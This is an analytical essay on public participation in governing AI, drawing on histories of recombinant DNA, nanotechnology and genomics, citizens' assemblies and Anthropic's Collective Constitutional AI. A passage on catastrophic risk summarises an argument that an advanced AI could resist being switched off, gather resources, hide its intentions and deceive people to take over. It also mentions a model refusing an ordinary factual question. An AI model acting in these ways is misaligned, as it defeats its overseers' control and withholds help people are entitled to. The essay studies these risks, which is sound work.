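In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for a pause in research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They feared, among other things, that harmless microbes might acquire cancer-causing genes. Most researchers complied. In February 1975 a group made up almost entirely of life scientists met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety rules that became the basis for federal guidelines the following year. People still cite Asilomar as the leading example of scientists governing themselves responsibly.

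Stilgoe (2023), writing ahead of that year's AI summit in Britain, draws a different lesson from the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The researchers whom the rules would bind had set that meeting's agenda, and he quotes Senator Ted Kennedy's complaint that "they were making public policy. And they were making it in private." Stilgoe considers a 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI more inclusive, but says its principles were "weak and speculative" and did little to make the technology more ethical. He wanted the British summit to hear from people whose lives and livelihoods AI might disrupt.

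Aidinoff and Kaiser describe what the usual story leaves out. On the evening the federal guidelines came out in June 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing on the research at Harvard and MIT. The city then assigned a review board to agree on rules that the council could accept, and threatened to ban the work if the board failed. The board met in public twice a week that autumn to hear scientists explain their plans to non-specialists and to host debates on rival safety protocols. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Groups in six other American towns and cities also worked out their own rules.

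This is better evidence for public involvement than the nanotechnology trials, because the process ended in law. The participants in the 2008 citizens' forum had no way to make anyone read their reports, whereas Harvard and MIT had to take the Cambridge board seriously. Aidinoff and Kaiser also credit the process with building the trust that let Cambridge become a centre of biotechnology. That is plausible, but Cambridge might have become one anyway because Harvard and MIT are there.

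The episode supports the STS case about risk more than the case about ownership and control, which worried so many people at "GM Nation?". Aidinoff and Kaiser describe a board that dealt with containment and inspection, and their account does not cover ownership or control. The episode also does not show that experts should wait for the public, since Berg's group spotted the danger and its moratorium gave others time to catch up. The two historians conclude only that self-policing is not enough.

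A city also has less power over AI than Cambridge had over its laboratories. It can decide whether its police buy facial recognition software, but a language model trained in another state will reach its residents whatever the council decides.

### Lessons from nanotechnology and genomics

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, writing in The Conversation in 2023, call nanotechnology the AI of its time. It raised fears of job losses and had its own extinction scenario, in which self-replicating "nanobots" turn everything on Earth into "gray goo". People protested, and extremists ran a bombing campaign against researchers. Maynard and Dudley think the field got past these problems because it involved a wide range of people, many of whom knew little about the science, which led to partnerships and agreed standards. They found AI far more exclusive, with the White House consulting company chiefs and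 Senate hearings favouring technical experts.

Maynard knows the history firsthand, having co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications. His and Dudley's evidence that engagement worked is mainly that nanotechnology went on to thrive, which is the instrumental standard of success. But the public may have stayed calm because the products on sale were, as Guston noted, far from revolutionary. People are unlikely to campaign against something they hardly notice, and chatbots are much harder to overlook. The achievements that Maynard and Dudley list also owe more to officials, specialists and organised groups than to panels of ordinary citizens.

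The sociologist and STS scholar Alondra Nelson prefers genomics as a model. In the 1990s the Human Genome Project set aside significant funding to study the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genetic research. Brigitte Nerlich discusses Nelson's 2025 letter to *Science* in *Participation at the core*, published by Making Science Public. Nelson wants an ELSI programme for AI, with ethical research integrated into the technical work, sustained funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. She sees bad advice from therapy chatbots and wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches as signs that AI lacks systematic safeguards.

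Jasanoff had expressed doubts about this kind of programme in April 2024, in the Harvard Gazette podcast episode *Is AI friend or foe?*. She recalled an early discussion of a "nanoethics" for nanotechnology, modelled on bioethics. A sceptic asked whether anybody knew of a single case in which bioethicists had told researchers to stop, and nobody answered. Jasanoff objects to treating ethics as "a kind of add-on", where people start from what a technology can do and then imagine the problems. She would start by asking what a good society needs and whether the technology helps.

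Another guest, the statistician Susan Murphy, described health algorithms that nudge patients, and her team's efforts to avoid overburdening them. Jasanoff admired this work but, turning to obesity, asked whether people should work only on nudges towards healthier eating or also discuss "how Lunchables get into the lunchbox". Lunchables are packaged meals for children, and designing the nudge more carefully would not raise the question of who sells them.

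Silence in one room is weak evidence, and an ethics programme can improve research without stopping it. But Nelson's proposal is open to Jasanoff's objection. If the money for ethics comes out of a technology's budget, the people who receive it depend on the technology going ahead. Nelson's insistence that community engagement be central may answer this objection, provided communities can discuss whether to build a system at all.

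It is also unclear who would pay for early deliberation on AI. Genomics had a large public project that could set aside a share of its budget. Stilgoe helps lead a British programme on responsible AI with £31 million over five years, and admits that this seems small compared with investment in the technology. Nerlich adds that companies control much of AI, that it develops quickly, and that many of the decisive choices are mathematical. A community might ask developers to aim for fairness between groups as well as accuracy, but someone then has to turn "fairness" into something a computer can optimise. Most engagement so far has concerned applications and interfaces, and left the core design to technical experts.

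### Anticipation inside AI research

Guston's programme had a route into the laboratory, and his doctoral student Brundage tried to build a similar one for AI. In *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage (2019) assessed the field against the four dimensions of responsible innovation and found it weak on all of them. Anticipation was underdeveloped, researchers reflected too little on their assumptions, inclusion was narrow, and the field had barely responded to ethical concerns. He thinks AI's generality makes anticipation harder and more important. Developers of a general-purpose system have to consider how other people might misuse it, and therefore whether and how to publish it.

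Brundage tried several methods. At workshops in 2017, he gathered experts' judgments about the future and had participants write scenarios. He also asked what kind of game an AI "arms race" would be. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so ending the race calls for a change in the incentives. In a Stag Hunt, each side would rather cooperate if it trusts the other to do the same, so reassurance might end the race.

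Brundage's most practical example is GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. He was involved in work that set out the model's possible beneficial and harmful uses to inform decisions about publishing it. This work did bring anticipation close to a company's decision, although the model already existed. The dissertation gives much less attention to inclusion than to foresight, but Brundage warns that unless more people take part, the tools of anticipation "might be used to entrench power".

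Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, offer technologists guidance on anticipation. They criticize computer scientists for either considering anticipation impossible or mentioning possible harms without doing anything about them. In their process, a team first plans whom to involve, what to count as part of the system and how to respond to what it learns. It then explores possible futures and acts on them, which may mean abandoning the product. Finally, it evaluates its own conduct. It should not use the accuracy of its forecasts as the measure, because a forecast of harm turns out wrong when the team prevents that harm.

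Their example is an imagined chatbot from the US Department of Veterans Affairs for veterans waiting for mental health counselling. A team that looked only at the software might check it for harmful replies. If the team also included veterans and social scientists, and treated the counselling service as part of the system, it might foresee managers using the chatbot's popularity to justify cutting in-person care. It could then press for a commitment against such cuts before launch.

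The guidance seems sensible, but the example is hypothetical and the paper reports no trial with a real team. The example also starts with the chatbot, whereas Jasanoff would presumably start with the waiting list, which the department might shorten by hiring more counsellors. Katzman and colleagues see company incentives as the main obstacle, since careful anticipation takes time and money. They want regulators to hold developers liable for harm if the developers skipped a step or did it badly, though they admit nobody has settled what standard to apply. They also want legal protection for employees who reveal risks, and a formal role for unions and community groups.

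Anticipatory governance can lose some of its content as it spreads. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, adopts Guston's definition but describes the aim as reducing "technological risks and uncertainty in decision-making", with methods such as trend analysis and scenarios. That description leaves out purposes, although the study does recognise that some versions are more imaginative and participatory. Stilgoe also seems to think the framework needs work. His keynote lecture in February 2026 was on "rethinking responsible innovation in AI", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Implications and inferences* (2026).

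### The dispute over catastrophic risk

The STS scholars Jasanoff and Stilgoe have mostly been critical of AI safety researchers, although both groups want people to think about a technology before its worst effects arrive. Many AI safety researchers fear that advanced AI could escape human control and even cause human extinction. Part of their work is alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that fit human values.

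In the Harvard Gazette podcast, Jasanoff said she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". She kept hearing AI linked with extinction, but seldom heard how one would lead to the other. She asked whether AI systems would seize nuclear arsenals or people would gradually lose the ability to think for themselves. She found the promises of AI much more specific than the threats. Stilgoe granted in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rung "important alarm bells", but he thought science-fiction scenarios had become a way to avoid confronting present dangers. In *Global risks and the organised irresponsibility of artificial intelligence* (2024), he calls the approach of the "safety" and "alignment" communities problematic and argues that people are imagining AI's risks in ways that serve a technological elite.

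Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related criticism in *Democratising Risk*. They argue that defining existential risk as the loss of future value ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable. They would therefore separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, but they do not suggest giving up the subject.

Jasanoff's complaint was about the media and fiction, and it applies to them better than to the research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had already examined how AI development could lead to extinction, and argued that a system need not reach human level to be dangerous. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, sets out the basic argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024).

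Häggström argues that machines could become vastly better than people at the skills needed to take over the world, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the best possible mind, and that they could do so fairly soon. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so without great care such a machine might end up with goals that leave no room for human welfare. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to hide its intentions until it was strong enough to prevail. It could persuade or deceive people into acting for it, so it would not need robots. Häggström concedes that the claims about goals are not proven, but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them. His argument describes a pathway of the kind Jasanoff asked for, though a very general one.

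*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more specific concerns from a survey of 272 experts, who chose from 24 risks the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). The experts were far from a consensus, and the question was about harm in general, not extinction. Even so, a government can prepare for cyberattacks in ways it cannot for an unexplained catastrophe. STS scholars share the experts' concern about the centralisation of power.

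Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms is partly an empirical question. Häggström quotes Stilgoe's complaint that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room", and replies that attention may not be fixed, since alarm about extinction could interest people in AI's other problems too. In a study reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that stories of existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that talk of existential risk could distract people somewhat if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms.

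Funders and governments may behave differently from participants in a study. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that the American funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, though work on present harms might not otherwise have received this money. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), policymakers shifted their attention away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, after two years of international AI conferences focused on safety.

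Stilgoe's complaint about science fiction is also hard to reconcile with anticipatory governance. It resembles Nordmann's objection to speculative debate, to which Guston replied that the public should be able to examine the visions behind the spending. That reply applies to AI too. AlgorithmWatch notes that OpenAI has offered grants for research on the safety of "superhuman AI systems". If a company takes such systems seriously enough to fund that research, the public has good reason to discuss them, including how they could go catastrophically wrong.

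The STS criticism is stronger on the question of who decides. Researchers studying how to make a superhuman system safe can easily take for granted that somebody will build one. But Häggström reports a growing feeling among safety researchers that alignment is no longer enough and that it may be necessary to slow the development of AI capabilities. Jasanoff regretted on the podcast that societies invest in accelerators and neglect the brakes. She and the safety researchers may therefore want some of the same things, though she would also want the public to have a say in when to slow down.

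## Public deliberation on AI in practice and the objections to it

Stilgoe proposes giving the public a say through citizens' assemblies, which are large mini-publics that usually meet over several sessions. His 2024 article in *Science*, *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, starts from a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". Stilgoe replies that if AI is the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt also expects, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

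By then some of these companies had begun to consult the public. Stilgoe welcomes this but thinks they are interested in "questions of design, not regulation". They would like society to agree on a set of values to build into their systems, but politics rarely produces such agreement. Questions about design let people say how a chatbot should answer, while questions about regulation also let them say where nobody should use one and who should pay when it does damage.

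### Three exercises compared

The table compares a panel that met alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, and a dialogue that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the British government.

| | People's Panel on AI | Collective Constitutional AI | AI skills dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 11 people, for four days | 1,002 US adults, online | 45 people, for about 13.5 hours |
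| What did organisers ask? | What they made of the summit week, and what should happen next | What rules a chatbot should follow | What skills people will need over the next 2, 5 and 10 years |
| Were purposes open? | Yes | Only the chatbot's behaviour | Only when participants raised them |
| Who had to respond? | Nobody | The researchers, who had promised to train a model on the results | Nobody |
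| What changed? | Members gained invitations and a role in later research | A research model behaved differently | Researchers took the draft scenarios to the next stage of their study |

The People's Panel came closest to discussing what Wilsdon and Willis had wanted people to discuss. Tennison and Davies explain in *Let's give people power over AI* that the Sortition Foundation picked the members at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, places and familiarity with AI. Retired engineers, carers, civil servants and tearoom owners questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit on a livestream. According to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023), written by the organisers, the members' priority questions were about where AI fits into the kind of lives people value, which is close to where Jasanoff would start.

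Davies lists the panel's seven recommendations in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. They include a global governing body with citizens on it, training for workers that employers might help fund, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models that investigators could open after something goes wrong. The members also wanted Britain to give citizens a central role in decisions about AI and to keep the panel going. Most of these recommendations are rather general. Davies (2023) summarises the panel's more specific red lines in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, including that AI should not replace judges or jurors.

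The members complained that they had heard too little during the week's events about the power technologists hold and AI's current harms. They also wanted to hear more about practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. They evidently felt they could attend to both present and catastrophic risks.

People from Google, Mozilla and the trade association TechUK responded politely at the final presentation, but none of them had to act on it. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people's experiences and opinions* acknowledges that the panel later contributed to an evidence review that a researcher presented in Parliament. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. These are gains in access, but it is hard to point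 to a decision about AI that the panel changed.

Anthropic's experiment did change how a model was trained. The company trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles for how the model should respond. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, replaced this list with one from the public. Participants voted on short statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

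To choose among these, the researchers sorted voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then scored each statement *s* by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 30 per cent in the other scores 0.285, even if the first group is much larger. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90 per cent support in one group and 80 per cent in the other would just miss it. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This method protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also discards statements the groups disagree about. It suits a company looking for shared values but would work badly for a debate about ownership or purpose.

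The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. In a standard test, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions, and the two did equally well at language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why the landing was real, while the other refused to answer. The 2008 forum on human enhancement produced nothing comparable, so this is useful evidence that public input can alter a technical system and perhaps improve it.

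It is weaker evidence for deliberation because the participants never talked to one another. They also had little control over the agenda. The moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity", reasoning that a constitution could not make the model do so. Huang and colleagues concede that they left out a company's organisational and governance decisions, and that their work might distract from these.

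The public did not keep its role either. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, which a small internal team had written with input from the model and a few outside experts.

The organisers of the British dialogue asked a narrower question, how people should prepare for AI, but much of the reply was about what companies and the government should do. A framing of the kind Jasanoff warned about had put that subject outside the remit. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, report that most participants did not expect to need more skills to use AI in the next ten years. They wanted to understand AI well enough to control it, so that it would operate only when they chose. They thought businesses should label AI-made content instead of relying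 on the public to spot it, and they strongly opposed using AI to replace teachers. The government department that supported the research could ignore these views, since the report states that its findings do not represent government policy.

Sciencewise, Britain's publicly funded dialogue programme, has a stricter rule. Its director, Katie Weeks (2026), writes in *Sciencewise* that every dialogue it supports must have clear links to a policy decision and a known audience. Her best example is a 2012 dialogue on a fertility treatment that uses genetic material from three people to prevent mitochondrial disease. The fertility regulator commissioned it and heard from more than 1,000 members of the public. Parliament approved the technique in 2015 with little controversy, and in 2025 the press reported the birth of eight babies free of the disease. Weeks is praising her own programme, and lack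 of controversy is the instrumental measure of success. Still, the regulator that commissioned the dialogue also had rules to write, which was not true of the commissioning body in any of the three AI exercises.

Open consultations seem to do no better. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found that governments that invite comments on AI lose much of what citizens tell them. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, according to George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers*. Most submissions came from academics, firms and policy insiders.

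### What people ask for and what companies build

Better listening may not be enough. Lawrence and Montgomery (2026) argue in *Mind the gap* that public dialogues have already shown developers clearly what people want, and that AI has mostly developed in another direction. In *Universities play a vital role in the future of AI*, they write that people have asked for almost a decade for technology that improves health, strengthens communities and supports democratic government. In a 2025 talk, *Mind the Gap*, Lawrence contrasted such priorities with the industry's focus on creative content and commercial applications. Lawrence and Montgomery consider the gap structural because the attention economy, in which firms compete for people's time and attention, sets the incentives for innovation.

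Their remedy is an "attention reinvestment cycle". A professional saves time by using AI and spends some of it adapting the tool and teaching colleagues, who then do the same. Planners in Cambridge, for example, are working with universities on a tool for analysing responses to public consultations, which could cut the staff time from over a year to two months. The cycle would continue if the planners used some of the time saved to help another council.

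However, an employer might prefer to save on salaries, and the authors accept that the cycle needs institutions that do not yet exist. They also want universities to bring the parties together, a role that would suit ai@cam, the University of Cambridge programme they run. The remedy also comes fairly late in the process. It gives nurses and planners more influence over how they use AI, but doesn't change who decides which large models to build.

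Companies could also reply that their sales are evidence of what people want. People who ask for better hospitals in a workshop do go home and use a chatbot to write a birthday poem, but using a product does not commit anyone to the view that research should have gone in that direction or should continue to.

### Is it too late?

Wilsdon and Willis thought "GM Nation?" came too late because the industry had made its commitments and the products had reached the shops. By that criterion, a public debate on whether to have chatbots at all would be several years late. Present-day AI is more established than GM crops were at the time of the GM debate, when British ministers could still refuse to let farmers grow them commercially. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, by Landemore's account, while Google's Gemini has more than 900 million and Meta AI about a billion. Companies have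 also spent heavily on chips and data centres and need customers to recover the cost.

In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, Jasanoff says it is "never too late for society to think carefully" about the direction of fast-developing technologies. She thinks there seems to be no time for this partly because societies have put innovation ahead of the greater good. She wants frontier technologies to be held continually to changing standards of democratic accountability.

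The claim that it is never too late is better read as saying that late control is harder but still possible, and that every technology has further choices ahead of it. Taken literally, the claim would give up the argument for going upstream: the timing of "GM Nation?" would not be much of a flaw, and Collingridge would have been wrong to worry that control becomes harder. On the better reading, "upstream" describes when a discussion takes place relative to a particular decision. A debate in 2026 comes after the chatbot but is still upstream of any decision to let AI systems replace judges.

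This reading keeps the word usable but makes it easy to misuse, since any discussion is upstream of some decision. To prevent that, organisers would have to name the decision, say who will make it and when, and show that it is still open. Collective Constitutional AI meets these conditions for one small decision, the choice of principles for a research model. The People's Panel had an earlier and much larger subject, but no particular decision to influence.

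### Companies decide

Early engagement on nanotechnology could at least appeal to public funders, but companies make most of the important choices about AI. Jasanoff notes in the Harvard Magazine interview that intellectual property rights close off much of the relevant knowledge. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed people about public participation in commercial AI laboratories. Interviewees said that participation takes a lot of resources, risks exploiting participants and fits poorly with company incentives. It is also difficult when a product has no definite context, because nobody can say whom to invite.

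Landemore lists several efforts by companies to consult the public, including Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual reality, which had nearly 6,500 participants in 32 countries. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views on AI. Landemore advised that programme and says it fell far short of what the company's reach could support. Most of the topics she mentions concern how a product should behave or what users hope to do with it, which supports Stilgoe's complaint about design.

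The best reply is that a government can have power over a company without funding it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. A liability law would affect decisions inside the laboratory without anyone having to see the company's plans, and a citizens' assembly could help settle what the law should require. This would move the deliberation from the company to the legislature, roughly where Stilgoe wants it. This approach depends on a legislature willing to act and on companies that cannot simply move elsewhere.

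### Speed

Models also change faster than a panel can report. Tennison and Davies report that members of the People's Panel learned that ChatGPT could not answer questions about today's weather. The organisers found that understanding such limits made people more hopeful. Chatbots now routinely look up the weather, so some of that hope rested on a limit that soon disappeared. The AI skills dialogue was about what people would need in two years' time, but the research was published at least ten months after it ended.

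Some of a panel's decisions go out of date more slowly, such as the red line on judges and jurors, which does not depend on how capable the latest model is. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests convening an assembly in advance to set bounds within which officials can react quickly, and asking assemblies afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This seems right for principles, though officials would still have to judge whether a new system falls within bounds set before it existed.

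Landemore would use AI to consult people faster. Chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do, and their answers would produce a draft global constitution within months. Participants would then discuss and revise the draft online, and national assemblies and a final global assembly could amend or replace it later. She grants that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She also cites an *Economist* investigation which found that AI models often hold more extreme values than the average respondent in any of 88 countries. A model that summarises humanity's answers might therefore skew them towards its own values, and the company that owns the model would have a stake in the result.

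### Rivalry between countries

One objection is that a country that pauses to deliberate may lose ground to one that does not. It applies to pausing rather than to deliberation itself, and none of the three exercises delayed any research. But an assembly that could never slow anything down would have little power, so advocates of assemblies still need to answer the objection.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of laboratories and governments. Earlier in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace. Landemore and Tang argue that the companies cannot simply agree on one, because the main American argument against binding rules is "If we slow down, China wins." They see the race as a Stag Hunt, one of the two games Brundage considered,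 so each side needs assurance that the others will slow down too. In their view, this requires inspection and a witness that all sides believe, and the assembly should fill that role because evaluators hired by the laboratories cannot.

Whether this would work depends on the payoffs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 4 if both sides slow down, 3 if it races while the other slows, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so slowing is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. A trusted witness who raises *p* above that level could end the race. But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better at every value of *p*, and the witness would make no difference.

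Landemore and Tang choose the first set of payoffs because they think a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the country that holds it. Governments will agree only if they take catastrophic risk seriously. This is awkward for STS scholars who regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction, because the best available reply to the objection from rivalry depends on that risk. It is also unclear why the Chinese or American government would trust an assembly more than its own intelligence services.

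### Are mini-publics too weak?

A randomly chosen panel disbands when its work is done. It has no members to mobilise, no votes to offer and no way to punish a minister who ignores it. Unions, churches and patients' associations have these things, and because they expect to meet their opponents again, they have reason to accept a compromise and make sure it holds. On this view, mini-publics treat politics as a search for the best argument, when much of it is a contest between organised interests.

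David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows a dispute of the other kind, over an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first but had to make room for patients and donors' families. The participants had strong, conflicting interests and took ten years to reach a result that most of them could accept. They had far more influence over a real algorithm than the People's Panel did. But ten years is a long time in AI, and kidney patients are easy to identify. Many people whom AI will affect belong to no group that could speak for them, and selection by lot is one of the few ways to include them. It also reduces the influence of determined campaigners, whom Tait worried about.

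The two approaches can work together. Tennison and Davies want unions, school governors and patients' associations to hold local discussions about AI and to press for change when the organisations introducing it refuse to listen. A union could quote a panel's red lines in a negotiation, which would give those red lines some of the force they lack.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, rejects involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that the case for wider participation is weak, because it does not answer a real need for legitimacy, and that such participation would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that participation consumes resources, which leads to injustice, that it has moral blind spots of its own, and that it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it. He would instead improve the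 democratic quality of the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions, though they grant that democratization may have drawbacks. The charge of duplication looks weak in Britain, where the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the law is patchy and that no single body coordinates AI regulation. The objection about resources is harder to dismiss, because four days of deliberation produced the considered views of 11 people, and the same money might have paid part of an inspector's salary.

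Himmelreich's alternative is nevertheless closer to Stilgoe's than the title of his article suggests, since both look to public institutions more than to companies. The mitochondrial dialogue could support either, because an existing regulator asked the public early, while the treatment was still illegal, and had the authority to use the answer.
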